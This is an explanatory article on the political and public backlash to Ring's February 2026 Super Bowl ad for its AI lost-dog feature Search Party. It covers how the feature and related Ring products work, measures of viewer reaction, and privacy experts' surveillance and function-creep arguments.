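# Political and public reaction to Ring's Search Party Super Bowl ad

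## The ad and the Ring features behind the dispute

Ring, Amazon's home-security company, is best known for its video doorbells. On 8 February 2026 it ran its first Super Bowl advertisement, a 30-second spot for Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs in footage from cameras around a neighbourhood. Many viewers thought the ad showed a mass surveillance network, and privacy experts and commentators on the left and right said much the same. Members of Congress wrote to Ring with formal demands. Four days after the game, Ring dropped a planned link with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras and search software to police. Ring said it did so because of the time and resources the project would need.

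Ring grew partly through deals with police departments, according to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*. The departments promoted the doorbells to residents and in return got a way to ask individual users for footage without a warrant. Ring scaled back these partnerships after heavy criticism. Its founder, Jamie Siminoff, left in 2023 and returned in 2025, and GeekWire reports that he has since revived the work with law enforcement. In a letter to Siminoff after the ad, Krishnamoorthi (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that about 10 million Americans have a Ring video doorbell, citing a 2023 news article.

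### What viewers saw

The ad, titled "Be a Hero in Your Neighborhood", ran on NBC in the third quarter. Its director, John Christopher Pina, set it to Harry Nilsson's song "Without You". Ads of Brands' *Miniac Partners With Ring on Super Bowl Ad* (2026), a trade notice published three days before the game, presented it as a gentle piece about hope and community for an audience that expects spectacle. Siminoff narrates the ad and, according to iSpot.tv's *Ring Super Bowl Commercials*, appears in it with his dog, Biscuit.

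In the ad, a young girl receives a puppy named Milo. "Pets are family," Siminoff says, adding that 10 million go missing every year. The girl then hangs up a "Lost Dog" sign, followed by signs from other families on other streets. Siminoff says the way people look for lost pets "hasn't changed in years — until now". People's *Ring Uses Its 2026 Super Bowl Ad*, which previewed the spot, describes an ending in which Milo turns up on a neighbour's camera and comes home.

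People argued about the part of the ad between the posters and the homecoming. Siminoff explains that posting one photo of a dog in the Ring app "starts outdoor cameras looking for a match". Blue circles spread from suburban houses as cameras across the neighbourhood switch on. In one shot, a box forms around the missing dog with the words "Milo Match". The narration ends by saying that Search Party has brought home more than a dog a day since launch and is free for everyone. Siminoff later conceded that the blue circles may have "triggered" people and promised fewer maps in future ads, according to a summary of The Verge's *After Search Party backlash, Ring is still avoiding the bigger questions*.

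*Super Bowl ads go for silliness, tears and nostalgia* (Durbin, Anderson and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes NBC's head of sports advertising, Peter Lazarus, as saying that 30 seconds of airtime cost $8 million on average and that a handful of spots cost $10 million or more. Commentators soon wrote as if Ring had paid exactly $8 million, but that figure is the average for the whole broadcast, and Ring may have paid more or less.

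The narration's figure of ten million is a yearly count of missing pets of all kinds, while Search Party looks only for dogs. Its other figure, "more than a dog a day", came to perhaps a hundred dogs or somewhat more by the night of the game, since Ring had scheduled the rollout to cameras for November 2025. Days before the game, Amazon announced that people without Ring cameras could now start a search. It also reported that users of Ring's local feed had posted over a million notices of lost or found pets in a single year. Among the reunited dogs it named was Nyx, from Wichita, Kansas, who had dug under a fence and whose owner found him within 15 minutes thanks to a neighbour's clip. The reunions are believable, but the announcement gives no count of searches started, and so no success rate, and some of these dogs would presumably have come home anyway.

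### How Search Party works

A dog's owner creates a lost-dog notice in the Ring app with a photo and a description, and the app offers to start a Search Party. The notice appears in Neighbors, Ring's app and feed for local posts, where people nearby can read it. The owner doesn't need a camera or a subscription. Ring's product page, *Be a hero in your neighborhood*, says that a search can run only around the pet owner's home and that Ring will restrict access for anyone it catches misusing the tool.

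The scan then runs on Ring's remote servers, although the ad and Ring's own descriptions loosely attribute it to the cameras. Jennifer Tuohy's *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default* (The Verge, 2025) explains that cameras send recordings to these servers, where software already checks them for people, vehicles and packages in order to send alerts, such as delivery notices. Search Party adds a check for a particular dog, triggered by someone other than the camera's owner. The software compares the posted photo with dogs in the recordings and picks out those that look similar.

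According to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*, Search Party analyses recorded, motion-triggered clips, not the live feed. It therefore has nothing to search on a camera whose owner stores no video, and storing video requires a Ring subscription. According to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*, the cheapest plan is $5 a month for one camera, and Ring keeps a subscriber's videos for 180 days unless the subscriber picks a shorter period.

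When the software finds a likely match, Ring alerts the camera owner but not yet the dog's owner, a detail the 30-second ad left out. The alert shows the photo of the missing dog beside the clip, under a line such as "Your camera may have spotted a missing dog!" The camera owner can ignore the alert, call the dog's owner directly, or share the clip. Sharing the clip also shares the location, and Ring posts the clip as a comment under the original notice. The camera owner decides separately for each alert, and the search expires after a few hours unless the dog's owner renews it.

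Ring asks the camera owner before sharing a clip with anyone else, but it runs the scan "without asking your permission each time", according to Consumer Reports. Much of the later argument depends on whether a speaker is talking about the scan or the sharing.

Ring's current help page, *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, lists every Ring doorbell and outdoor camera as compatible with the feature. Two models that work indoors or out, the Stick Up Cam and the Outdoor Cam, take part only if the owner has set the installation type to "Outdoor". Indoor cameras are excluded. Search Party began in the United States and now also runs in the United Kingdom.

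Search Party is also on by default. Tuohy checked her own cameras in early October 2025, the week of the announcement, and found all of them already set to take part, weeks before the search was due to go live. Siminoff's email to customers that week told them they could "always turn off Search Party". This makes the setting opt-out, meaning it stays on until the user turns it off, rather than opt-in, which would require the user to turn it on. There is a separate dispute over whether an opt-out design amounts to consent, from camera owners or from the people their cameras film.

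To switch off Search Party, an owner opens the app's menu, then Control Center, then Search Party, and disables "Search for Lost Pets" for all cameras or for chosen ones. Krishnamoorthi complained of a "six-step process". The current help page lists six numbered steps, but the sixth is for Fire Watch, a different function in the same menu. Fire Watch checks subscribers' outdoor cameras for smoke and flames when Watch Duty, a non-profit that tracks wildfires, reports a fire nearby. Like Search Party, it is on by default and lets owners decide whether to share images. It played almost no part in the dispute over the ad.

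### Familiar Faces, Community Requests and the Flock link

Search Party is separate from three other Ring projects that people often discussed with it: facial recognition, police requests for video, and the deal with Flock Safety. Each had its own purpose and rules about who could start it.

Familiar Faces, Ring's facial recognition feature, lets a camera owner attach names to faces, so that an alert reads "Chris at Front Door" instead of just saying that a person is there. According to Ring's current help page, *Familiar Faces*, the feature is off by default and stores up to 50 profiles. It requires a paid plan or a trial, and it is unavailable in Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec because of local laws. To recognise the people an owner has named, the software has to scan every clear face that comes within range, which is at best 9 to 13 feet for the newer cameras. It files strangers'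 faces under "New Faces" and deletes them if they do not reappear within 30 days. These face scans are biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. Ring (2025) confirmed in written answers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that this processing happens in the cloud and not on the device. A Ring spokesperson told Tuohy that Search Party, by contrast, "is not designed to process human biometrics".

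Community Requests lets local police and fire departments ask camera owners for video. The agency investigating an incident posts a notice in Neighbors with the details, the time in question, a map of the area and an investigation code. Ring notifies camera owners inside that area, who can send video or ignore the notice, and the agency does not learn who ignored it. Anything they send goes to Axon Evidence, an evidence-management system from the police equipment company Axon. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, the investigator automatically receives the sender's home address and email address, and the sender cannot take the video back. In November 2025 Amazon (2025) told Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that 2,723 police departments were on the wider service through which agencies post in Neighbors. Sending a Community Request also requires an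 Axon account, so the number of departments able to do so was probably smaller.

To owners, a Community Request looks much like a Search Party alert, since both notify them of something that happened nearby and let them share footage or ignore the notice. But Ring sends a Community Request to every owner in the area without first scanning their footage for the suspect. Owners who want to help look through their own recordings, and can search them by typing a description such as "blue sedan". Ring has also said that it does not include Search Party footage in Community Requests.

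The planned link with Flock Safety would have given police a second way to send Community Requests. Flock runs one of the largest networks of automated licence-plate readers in the United States. Its cameras operate in thousands of communities and photograph billions of plates a month. Ring announced in *Ring Expands Community Requests to Additional Community Safety Partners* (2025) that police using two Flock software platforms, FlockOS and Flock Nova, would be able to send requests from them "in the coming months". These requests would have followed the same rules as those sent through Axon, and Ring users would have been just as free to ignore them. Ring and Flock cancelled the plan before any of it was running, and both say Flock never received a Ring customer's video.

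The Flock deal had no connection with the dog search. An Associated Press report, published by Fortune as *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea* (2026), stated that Search Party "was not related to Flock". Others conflated the two. Techdirt's *Ring's Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026) wrongly described the ad as turning "Ring and Flock Safety's network of cameras" into a digital lost-dog poster. It also described Search Party as a way for people to get recordings from other people's cameras, without mentioning that the camera owner decides whether to share them. Markey deliberately linked Search Party to Familiar Faces. His letter, sent three days after the ad, asked Amazon to end Familiar Faces, arguing that both features use the same kind of image recognition (Markey, 2026).

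The confusion was somewhat understandable, because all of these projects use the same cameras and app, and Ring released or announced them within about six weeks of one another in autumn 2025. A critic can accept that they are separate today and still ask how hard it would be to combine them and whether Ring intends to.

### Who holds the keys to the video

Search Party, Familiar Faces and Ring's other smart alerts work only if the company's servers can decrypt a customer's recordings. Ring has long encrypted video both in transit to the cloud and in storage, but under the old default it also held the keys, so its systems could decrypt the video whenever a feature needed it. With end-to-end encryption, which Ring has offered as an option since 2021, only the user's enrolled devices hold the keys, and Ring cannot view the files it stores. Turning it on disables a number of features, including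 facial recognition and AI video search, because they need servers that can process decrypted video. A dog search that runs in Ring's cloud should be impossible on end-to-end encrypted video for the same reason.

In August 2026 Ring announced a middle option, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE). According to Ring's white paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), Ring receives a copy of the keys, can use it only inside a sealed part of its servers and only for features the customer has active, and deletes it after 24 hours. After that, Ring can process a recording only if the customer's app supplies the key again. Ring plans to make TAKE the default for all customers once the rollout is complete, and end-to-end encryption remains optional.

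### Timeline

Accounts of Search Party's launch date differ by up to two months because some writers use the date it was announced and others use the date it reached cameras. The list gives both dates.

- 4 September 2025: Ring (2025) begins rolling out Community Requests, with Axon as its partner.
- 30 September 2025: Ring unveils Search Party at an Amazon launch event, as Digital Camera World reported. It announces Familiar Faces the same week.
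- Early October 2025: Siminoff emails customers about Search Party. In a separate email to all Ring employees he sets out larger ambitions for it.
- 16 October 2025: Ring announces the planned link between Community Requests and Flock Safety.
- November 2025: the scheduled start of Search Party on outdoor cameras in the United States.
- December 2025: the scheduled start of Familiar Faces in the United States and Canada.
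- 8 February 2026: the ad airs during the Super Bowl.
- 11 February 2026: Markey writes to Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, calling for an end to Familiar Faces.
- 12 February 2026: Ring (2026) announces that it and Flock have cancelled their planned link. Community Requests continue through Axon.
- 18 February 2026: 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs* makes public Siminoff's October email to staff, with its phrase "first for finding dogs".
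- 26 February 2026: Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a House oversight subcommittee, sends Siminoff seven requests for information and documents, due by 12 March.
- 26 August 2026: Amazon announces TAKE, with a phased rollout from September.

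## How viewers reacted, and how far the reaction can be measured

By the morning after the game, people were calling the ad sinister. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, had praised Search Party on X as a "compelling" use of AI that had found 99 dogs in 90 days. PetaPixel's *People Are Freaked Out by the Ring Doorbell Camera Super Bowl Ad* collected some of the responses. One person told Jassy that Amazon was launching a mass surveillance product and calling it dog rescue. Another posted a joke in which the government wonders how to get Americans to accept constant surveillance, Ring suggests puppies, and the Americans cheer.

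The word "dystopian" came up repeatedly, on both sides of politics. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, quoted a viewer who thought the ad resembled "something out of a dystopian thriller" and asked who would install the cameras now. Others swore off the brand, and some didn't change their minds when Ring dropped Flock. "Cool, still never buying a Ring," wrote a Reddit user whom Futurism quoted after the cancellation.

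### Removed cameras, a dog account and a parody

Some owners filmed themselves taking their cameras down. Maggie Butler, an artist in Seattle, pulled hers off the porch and gave it the middle finger. She had bought it to guard against package theft but now worried about government access to the data. Her video drew more than 3.2 million views. David Pogue wrote in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad* of people smashing their cameras on video. Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash* reported that Reddit users claimed to be asking Amazon for refunds.

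PetaPixel's *Wyze Mocks Ring as Super Bowl Ad Fallout Continues* also connected the returns of Ring cameras to tensions in Minnesota and to viral posts accusing Ring of working with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Ring denies partnering with ICE or sharing video with it. An owner who returned a camera that week may have been reacting to the ad, the Flock deal, the ICE rumour or all three.

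WeRateDogs, a set of humorous accounts that rate photos of people's pets, was perhaps the most awkward critic for Ring. Its founder, Matt Nelson, has nearly 20 million followers across Instagram, X and TikTok, according to The Ringer. In a video a few days after the game, Nelson said the ad used people's love of dogs to "manufacture consent for mass surveillance". He argued that Ring's business was never about lost pets but about "turning private homes into surveillance outposts".

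Nelson also warned that the Flock deal, which had not yet launched, would let footage reach police and ICE through a "warrantless and anonymous" request service. He was right that police need no warrant to send a Community Request, but owners choose whether to respond, and those who do are not anonymous to the investigator.

Wyze, a rival camera company founded by former Amazon employees, parodied the ad. The parody repeats Ring's line that the search for lost dogs "hasn't changed in years", then lists things that have changed it, such as microchips, tracking tags and social media. It says Wyze's version of the technology needs the computing power of "a small, dictator-led nation state", and adds, "We could find literally anyone, but we only use this technology to find lost ..." Because Wyze sells competing cameras, the parody is poor evidence of what the public felt, but it does suggest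 that Wyze expected viewers to get the joke without an explanation of Search Party.

### What PeakMetrics counted

The most detailed figures on the online reaction come from PeakMetrics, which sells media monitoring to companies. PeakMetrics' *How Ring's Super Bowl LX Ad Sparked a Privacy Firestorm* counted 82,688 mentions of Ring on Twitter (now X) around the game and sorted mentions by tone:

| Mentions | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
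|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions of Ring | 14.1% | 48.9% | 37.0% |
| About the Super Bowl ad | 35.2% | 24.4% | 40.4% |
| About Flock Safety | 4.4% | 61.4% | 34.2% |

In the middle row, mentions that PeakMetrics classed as being about the ad were, surprisingly, more often positive than negative, by about 1.4 to 1. That ratio was far below the 34 to 1 that PeakMetrics' *Who Really Won Super Bowl LX?* reports for Lay's crisps, but higher than the ratios for Cadillac and the betting company Fanatics, whose ads both drew more negative mentions than positive ones.

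PeakMetrics' figures for the ad category don't show that people on Twitter liked the ad. The category includes publicity and news coverage from before the game, and its share of Ring mentions fell from 60.1% on 7 and 8 February to 21.0% on the 9th and 9.0% on the 10th. By then people were discussing police access, immigration enforcement and Flock. Someone who saw the ad and then posted angrily about police access may well have been counted outside the ad category. PeakMetrics doesn't explain how it sorted mentions into categories or scored tone, and software has trouble detecting sarcasm like "PUPPIES!!!!!"

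Flock accounts for at most about half of the negative mentions by PeakMetrics' own figures, yet PeakMetrics attributes the negative balance "almost entirely" to Flock. The estimate of half assumes that Flock held its highest reported daily share, 40.2% of mentions on 13 February, all week. The other negative mentions must have come from people complaining about something else, such as the ad, the cameras or Amazon.

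It is also unclear which day was the peak. PeakMetrics states that 10 February, two days after the game, was the busiest day, ahead of Super Bowl Sunday. But the same study describes Twitter mentions as "peaking at 34,770 on game day and again two days later", which suggests a tie. Two days at that level would leave only about 13,000 mentions for the rest of the week, which seems low given that the Flock cancellation set off new coverage. The later peak most likely appears when news sites and Reddit are counted along with Twitter. PeakMetrics attributes that peak more to news coverage and Reddit than to immediate reactions to the ad. Much of the backlash, then, probably came from people responding to what they had read about Ring since the game.

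PeakMetrics found calls to boycott or cancel in 17.1% of relevant mentions. One widely shared thread urged people to "throw your ring camera in the trash", but also to cancel Spotify and avoid Starbucks, so some of these calls were part of a broader boycott that included Ring. PeakMetrics rated 6.2% of the activity as likely automated, compared with 9% to 16% for most consumer brands that week, so bots don't explain most of the anger. However, the suspected bots received about 2.5 times as many retweets per post as accounts it judged unlikely to be bots.

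The study's "potential reach" figure of 154.7 billion is worth ignoring. It is nearly 20 times the world's population, so it must count the same audiences many times.

### Why the posts cannot stand for the audience

About 124.9 million people watched the game, according to Nielsen figures reported by Quad (2026), a marketing company. Twitter had roughly one mention of Ring for every 1,500 viewers. The share of viewers who posted there was probably smaller than that, because one person can post many times and some people who posted had not watched the game.

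People who post on social media are not a random sample of the public. In June 2026, YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) asked 1,003 American adults how often they post. 36% said very or somewhat often, 43% said not very often, and 21% said they never post or have no account. Viewers who felt watched also had more reason to post about the ad than viewers who were mildly pleased by it.

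Sharing also made the boycott more prominent. Posts about the ad averaged 7.2 retweets in PeakMetrics' data, while copies of the boycott thread got more than 920 each. Twitter users that week would therefore have seen the boycott far more often than the number of accounts posting about it would suggest. View counts are also a poor measure of agreement, since the 3.2 million views of Butler's video include repeat views and views by people who found it silly or have never owned a camera.

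### How the ad scored with viewers

Several companies asked people to rate the Super Bowl ads directly, and Ring's ad did well with all of them. The result most often contrasted with the backlash is its tenth place in USA Today's Ad Meter, where it tied with Amazon's ad for its Alexa assistant. More About Advertising's *The big winners in a below par Super Bowl ad fest* confirms the ranking by reprinting the full list, whose top scores match those in USA Today's own release. But Ad Meter voters choose to take part, and USA Today describes them as a "passionate national audience of sports and pop culture fans", so this measure also has a selection problem.

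The polling company HarrisX (2026) ran a better test. It showed each of 9,707 adults, a nationally representative group, up to five ads chosen at random, so people rated Ring's ad whether or not they had strong feelings about it. More than 500 people judged each ad on eight measures, including appeal, believability and effect on the advertiser's reputation. The advertising-research firms iSpot and System1 also tested the ads with consumers. iSpot's results appear in EMARKETER's *The top three Super Bowl ads tapped into emotion and brand recognition*, and System1's appear in its own *AI Killed Big Game Ad Effectiveness*.

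| Rating | Ring's score | For comparison | Ring's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSpot likeability, via EMARKETER | 755 out of 950 | Super Bowl norm: 641 | 1st |
| HarrisX | 91.8 out of 100 | Winner (Lay's): 93.2 | 2nd of 70 |
| System1 | 4.5 out of 5.9 stars | Average: 2.7 | 6th |
| Ad Meter, via More About Advertising | 3.33 | Winner: 4.00; last: 2.06 | Tied 10th of 54 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in OutKick's *Internet Bullies Ring Doorbell Into Canceling Surveillance State* that the ad was "nearly universally reviled". It was among the better-liked ads of the night and did especially well for an ad about AI, as System1's average for those was 2.1 stars.

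However, the people in these tests were judging a 30-second film about a girl and her dog. None of the published measures covers whether a camera should join a search by default, or whether police might one day use something similar. A viewer could be moved by Milo's return and still turn the feature off after reading how it works. HarrisX published its ranking on 12 February without giving interview dates, so it is unclear whether its respondents had already heard criticism that may have affected their answers.

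### Polls, sales and returns

No published poll appears to have asked a representative sample of Americans, or of Ring owners, what they think of Search Party. The nearest evidence is about video doorbells in general. In April 2026, two months after the ad, Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) found that 41% of 2,183 adults had a video doorbell at home, up from 33% in July 2023. Of those with a doorbell or another connected device, 57% were very or somewhat concerned about how much information it collects and shares, compared with 54% in 2023, a difference within sampling error. The surveys were almost three years apart and gave no separate result for Ring, so a dip in ownership in February could easily have gone undetected. But there is no sign that Americans are turning against doorbell cameras as a whole.

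Two polls on licence-plate readers like Flock's had different results, and neither asked about doorbell cameras. CivicScience found in 2026 that 43% of adults supported licence-plate readers and 36% opposed them. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?*, published in September 2026, found that a majority opposed police use of Flock cameras. Navigator asked about Flock after news stories about officers misusing the system, which may explain some of the difference.

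Sales and return figures would show what owners did, not just what they told pollsters. Neither Amazon nor Ring appears to have published sales, return or subscription figures for the months after the ad. ASINsight's *Best Selling Ring Video Doorbell on Amazon* (2026) estimates that the top listing took more than 10,000 orders in February, but without a figure for an earlier month, the estimate can't show whether orders rose or fell. In June, Kenney's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* (2026) described the removals and returns but reported "no evidence of a mass exodus yet".

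The videos are a weak guide to how Ring's customers reacted overall, because there are so many customers. If 100,000 people had thrown out their doorbells, their videos could have filled social media for weeks, but they would have been only 1% of the roughly 10 million Americans thought to have one. Owners who kept the camera but switched off Search Party, which one Reddit thread explained how to do, wouldn't appear in sales or return figures.

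### Markey's "overwhelming opposition"

In his letter to Amazon, Markey wrote that the public had "demonstrated its overwhelming opposition" to the image recognition behind Familiar Faces. As evidence, he pointed to social media posts with "thousands of engagements" (likes, replies and shares) and users' promises to remove their Ring doorbells or never buy one. He cited a single HuffPost article for all of this. The excerpt of that article in Briefly's *Social Media Users Vow Never To Buy Ring Cameras* uses the milder phrase "some social media backlash". One of the posts it quotes was evidently Markey's own, since the post's author recalls writing to Ring about facial recognition months earlier.

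Thousands of engagements with posts can't establish overwhelming opposition among an audience of 125 million, and the best survey of viewers found that they liked the ad. Markey also treated the posts as evidence of opposition to Familiar Faces, a different product that the ad never mentioned, although people were mostly reacting to the dog search.

He would have had better evidence for a claim about worry. CivicScience found that 83% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about the collection of biometric data such as face scans. But people who are concerned about a technology don't always want it banned. When YouGov asked about banning facial recognition by law enforcement, a use many people would find more alarming than facial recognition in a doorbell, 43% were in favour, 35% were against and 22% weren't sure. A lack of data also weakens Siminoff's reply that the public overreacted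 because they didn't understand the feature, as nobody has measured how many critics misunderstood it.

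## Privacy experts: a friendly face on mass surveillance

Privacy experts had criticised Ring for years before the Super Bowl, and most of what they said about the ad built on those earlier criticisms. Chris Gilliard, a surveillance researcher about to publish the book *Luxury Surveillance*, told 404 Media that Ring was clumsily trying to "put a cuddly face on a rather dystopian reality". He described that reality as "widespread networked surveillance" by a company with "cozy relationships with law enforcement" and other surveillance firms.

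Gilliard criticized both the ad's emotional framing and Ring's ties to police. Many companies use sentimental ads or work with police, but the combination strengthens his criticism because a viewer thinking about a girl and her puppy is less likely to wonder who else might want to search the footage.

### Why a puppy

Gilliard had used the same word in 2020, when he wrote that Ring's online collection of customer clips mixed "cuddly family-friendly videos" with alarming ones, making the company look like a friend in good times and a protector in bad. *Squeeveillance* (Benjamin, 2024) built on that remark. The title comes from "squee", the delighted noise people make at something cute. Benjamin argues that people who coo over a doorbell clip of a bear or a toddler also come to accept the camera that filmed it.

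Benjamin's main example is *Ring Nation*, a television show of amusing doorbell clips that Amazon-owned companies began producing in 2022. Senator Markey called it "an outright advertisement" at the time. 404 Media describes the show as part of a softer image that Ring adopted after Siminoff left in 2023, but he was still there when the show started.

Benjamin closely read clips and their captions but did not measure how the clips affect viewers' attitudes. The Super Bowl ad was a rough test of the idea. People who rated the ad scored it well, so the puppy worked as entertainment, but a great many others still noticed the cameras.

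People were evidently using Ring's app to look for lost pets well before Search Party existed, so Ring did not invent the lost-dog story as a cover. In January 2024, Kuhn (2024), a Ring manager, wrote in *Ring Announces New Neighbors App Features, Sunsets Request for Assistance Post* that the Neighbors app had helped reunite more than 300,000 missing pets with their owners, though that figure is the company's own.

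### What the software might look for next

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the most specific prediction of any of the groups in its response, published on 10 February, two days after the game. Familiar Faces can recognise a particular person at one camera, and Search Party can look for a particular dog at many cameras. "It doesn't take much to imagine Ring eventually combining these two features," EFF (2026) wrote. Together they would allow a search for a particular person across a neighbourhood. The prediction is plausible partly because Ring already has both features.

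In a USA Today interview quoted by PetaPixel, Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said the power of these networks "may be applied to puppies today, but where else might it be applied?" He worried, for example, about searches for people wearing T-shirts with certain political messages. Software could do that by matching clothes instead of faces, so a promise not to process human biometrics would not rule it out.

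Stanley argued more broadly that AI makes large stores of video as easy to search as text. Police once had to watch recordings clip by clip, which limited how many people they could follow. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, 2024) treats the time, money and labour that a search requires as a form of privacy protection. When searching becomes easy, people lose that protection even if no law changes and nobody installs another camera.

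Stanley also cited a real case of political misuse. Police in a small Kansas city used licence-plate readers to track a government critic whom they suspected of hanging anti-fascist posters, according to the San Antonio Observer's *How Ring's Super Bowl Ad Sparked a Privacy Debate* (2026). Stanley pointed out that the officers ran no such searches for residents who put up missing-pet flyers. The case involved a police system, not privately owned doorbells, so it shows how some officers will use a searchable network but not that Ring would let them.

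### Who controls the video, and who profits

On 13 February the ACLU published a fuller version of the argument, partly in the same words as Stanley's remarks. It overstated Search Party's reach by saying the feature searches the video of every customer who hasn't opted out, when it covers only outdoor cameras near the dog's home. But the ACLU made two other points that don't depend on how far a search reaches.

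The ACLU wrote that unless a customer's video is end-to-end encrypted, a cloud company "100% has control over it". Ring's limits on access and sharing are company policies, which it can change with an email that few customers will read closely. The ACLU advised people who want a camera to buy one that stores video on their own computer, where the government needs a warrant to seize it. Six months later, Ring announced new default encryption, which is directly relevant to the ACLU's concern about control.

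A case in the news that month raised the same worry about Google's Nest cameras. FBI agents were searching for Nancy Guthrie, the missing mother of the television presenter Savannah Guthrie. The bureau's director, Kash Patel, said they had recovered doorbell footage "that people would think would normally be deleted", Axios reported. Many people would be glad the agents had it, but the recovery also showed that owners may not know how long a company can retrieve their recordings.

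The ACLU also pointed to Ring's commercial incentive. Each camera that joins Search Party makes the feature more useful to every dog owner nearby. A rival with better cameras can't match it without a network of similar size, so the feature protects Ring's market share. Ring therefore has a business reason to keep finding uses for its cameras as a group, even if nobody at the company cares about surveillance. This is a good reason to expect more networked features, but not any particular kind, because a feature that looks for smoke would strengthen the network just as one that looks for people would.

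Jeramie Scott, who directs the surveillance oversight program at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), was even more critical of Ring's motives. "Ring is just trying to protect its bottom line," he said in *The problem with doorbell cams*, a Guardian article of 14 February that EPIC (2026) excerpted. Ring had dropped the Flock deal two days earlier, but Scott expected the company to keep expanding its surveillance capabilities unless the federal government added protections.

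The cancelled deal didn't reassure Scott, because a company that backs out for financial reasons can later change its mind for the same reasons. But financial motives also give Ring a reason to avoid features that drive customers away, at least while customers are paying attention.

### Solove on individual choice

In *Three TV Commercials Show What's Wrong with Big Tech, Privacy, and AI*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2026) asked, "If the cameras can be used to track down dogs, then why not people?" He compared new technology to the candy house in "Hansel and Gretel", which delights the children until they learn why the witch is feeding them.

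His more original argument was a reply to Siminoff, who had said that Ring was unlike mass surveillance because customers choose what to do with their own homes. Solove answered that the problem is collective. A person can refuse to take part, but "if enough of your neighbors do, then you're in a surveillance society". Someone who walks past ten houses with cameras can't use the Ring app to keep themselves out of the footage, and switching off Search Party at home removes only their own camera from the search.

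This argument holds even if Ring keeps every promise it has made, because it depends on the number of cameras, not on what the company might do later. Whether passersby have consented to the surveillance is a separate legal and ethical dispute.

Solove was less convincing when he wrote that the government has "ready access" to data once a company has gathered it. When Ring ended an earlier police request tool in 2024, GeekWire reported that police would need a warrant for footage unless they could show an emergency. Police have since gained another way to get footage, Community Requests, but it requires the camera owner's consent. Solove's underlying complaint was that the law itself provides little protection, and a company's policy can't make up for that.

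### The argument step by step

The experts emphasised different things, but their warnings about the future share a structure:

1. Ring's cameras already supply a network of footage that software can search.
2. Software that looks for a dog could look for something else, including a person.
3. Companies tend to widen the use of what they build, especially when doing so pays.
4. So, unless something prevents it, Ring's network will probably come to be used to look for people.

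The first premise is true, although Ring limits each search by area and time. The second premise is a technical claim that needs its own evidence. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

Privacy scholars call this kind of widening function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes other than its original one. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system properly does. Suppose Ring let people search for cats, then stolen bicycles, then missing children, then suspects. Each step might look like a small addition, but together they would transform a lost-property service into a system for tracking people.

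Koops also notes that the term "function creep" is pejorative. People use it to call for debate about a change that might otherwise go unnoticed. The label doesn't show that the change is bad, and many people would welcome a search for a missing child.

Hartzog and colleagues accept that slippery slope arguments are often fallacious, but they argue that privacy is an exception because each step changes how people judge the next one. The same reasoning can be used against the objection that Ring could search only for dogs forever, and that the public could object if it ever proposed searching for people. Hartzog and colleagues distinguish "privacy chops", which carry a significant and immediate risk of harm, from "privacy nicks", which expose people a little more but seem tolerable at the time. American law mostly ignores nicks and judges intrusions partly by what people expect, so it permits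 more watching as people get used to being watched.

Search Party closely fits Hartzog and colleagues' description of a nick, since it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because software checked a clip for a lost dog. They list doorbell cameras among the sources of nicks, and the spread of video doorbells to about two in five American homes is consistent with their account. The reaction to the ad fits less well, because they write that nicks often fail to raise social alarms, and this one caused strong public alarm. People can evidently still object to a small step when a 30-second ad shows them the whole network.

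Selinger, one of the three, had already applied this reasoning to Ring in *Amazon's Ring: Surveillance as a Slippery Slope*, a paper he wrote with Darrin Durant. Hendrix (2021) invited him and Gilliard to discuss it on the podcast *The Sunday Show*. According to Benjamin's summary of the paper, a product that makes its owners feel safe today discourages them from thinking about what would happen if everyone had one.

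### Ring's police partnerships, ended and revived

The experts' distrust also rests on Ring's history. EFF says Ring was courting police departments with giveaways as early as 2016. *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch*, a law-journal commentary, quotes EFF's description of a "vicious cycle" in which police promote Ring, Ring makes people afraid for their homes, and Amazon sells more cameras.

By early 2020 more than 500 police departments had partnered with Ring, according to The New York Times' *Who's Watching Your Porch*. Departments could use an online portal to have Ring ask camera owners near an investigation for their video. Owners could refuse, but the public couldn't see what police were asking for. In June 2021 Ring replaced this system with Request for Assistance, a tool that required agencies to post their requests publicly in Neighbors, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon's finally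 put a stop to the one thing*.

Ring shut that tool down in January 2024. Kuhn's announcement mentioned this near the end, after introducing Best of Ring, a selection of popular clips, and Ring Moments, a category for posts about things other than crime and safety. The company gave no reason for ending police requests, according to PBS's *Ring will no longer allow police to request doorbell camera footage* (2024). EFF credited public pressure, which is plausible, though Ring never confirmed it.

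With Siminoff back in charge, Ring revived police requests in September 2025 as Community Requests, about 20 months after closing the earlier tool. This is good evidence that Ring's concessions can be temporary, but weaker evidence of function creep, because Ring revived an old use of its cameras rather than turning a harmless feature into a harmful one.

EFF says Ring used to give police "warrantless access" to footage. Often this meant that an officer asked the owner for video and the owner agreed, which requires no warrant. EFF has also criticised cases in which police obtained video with neither a warrant nor the owner's consent. Those cases are more troubling, and they could still happen after the 2024 change because Ring kept its exception for emergencies.

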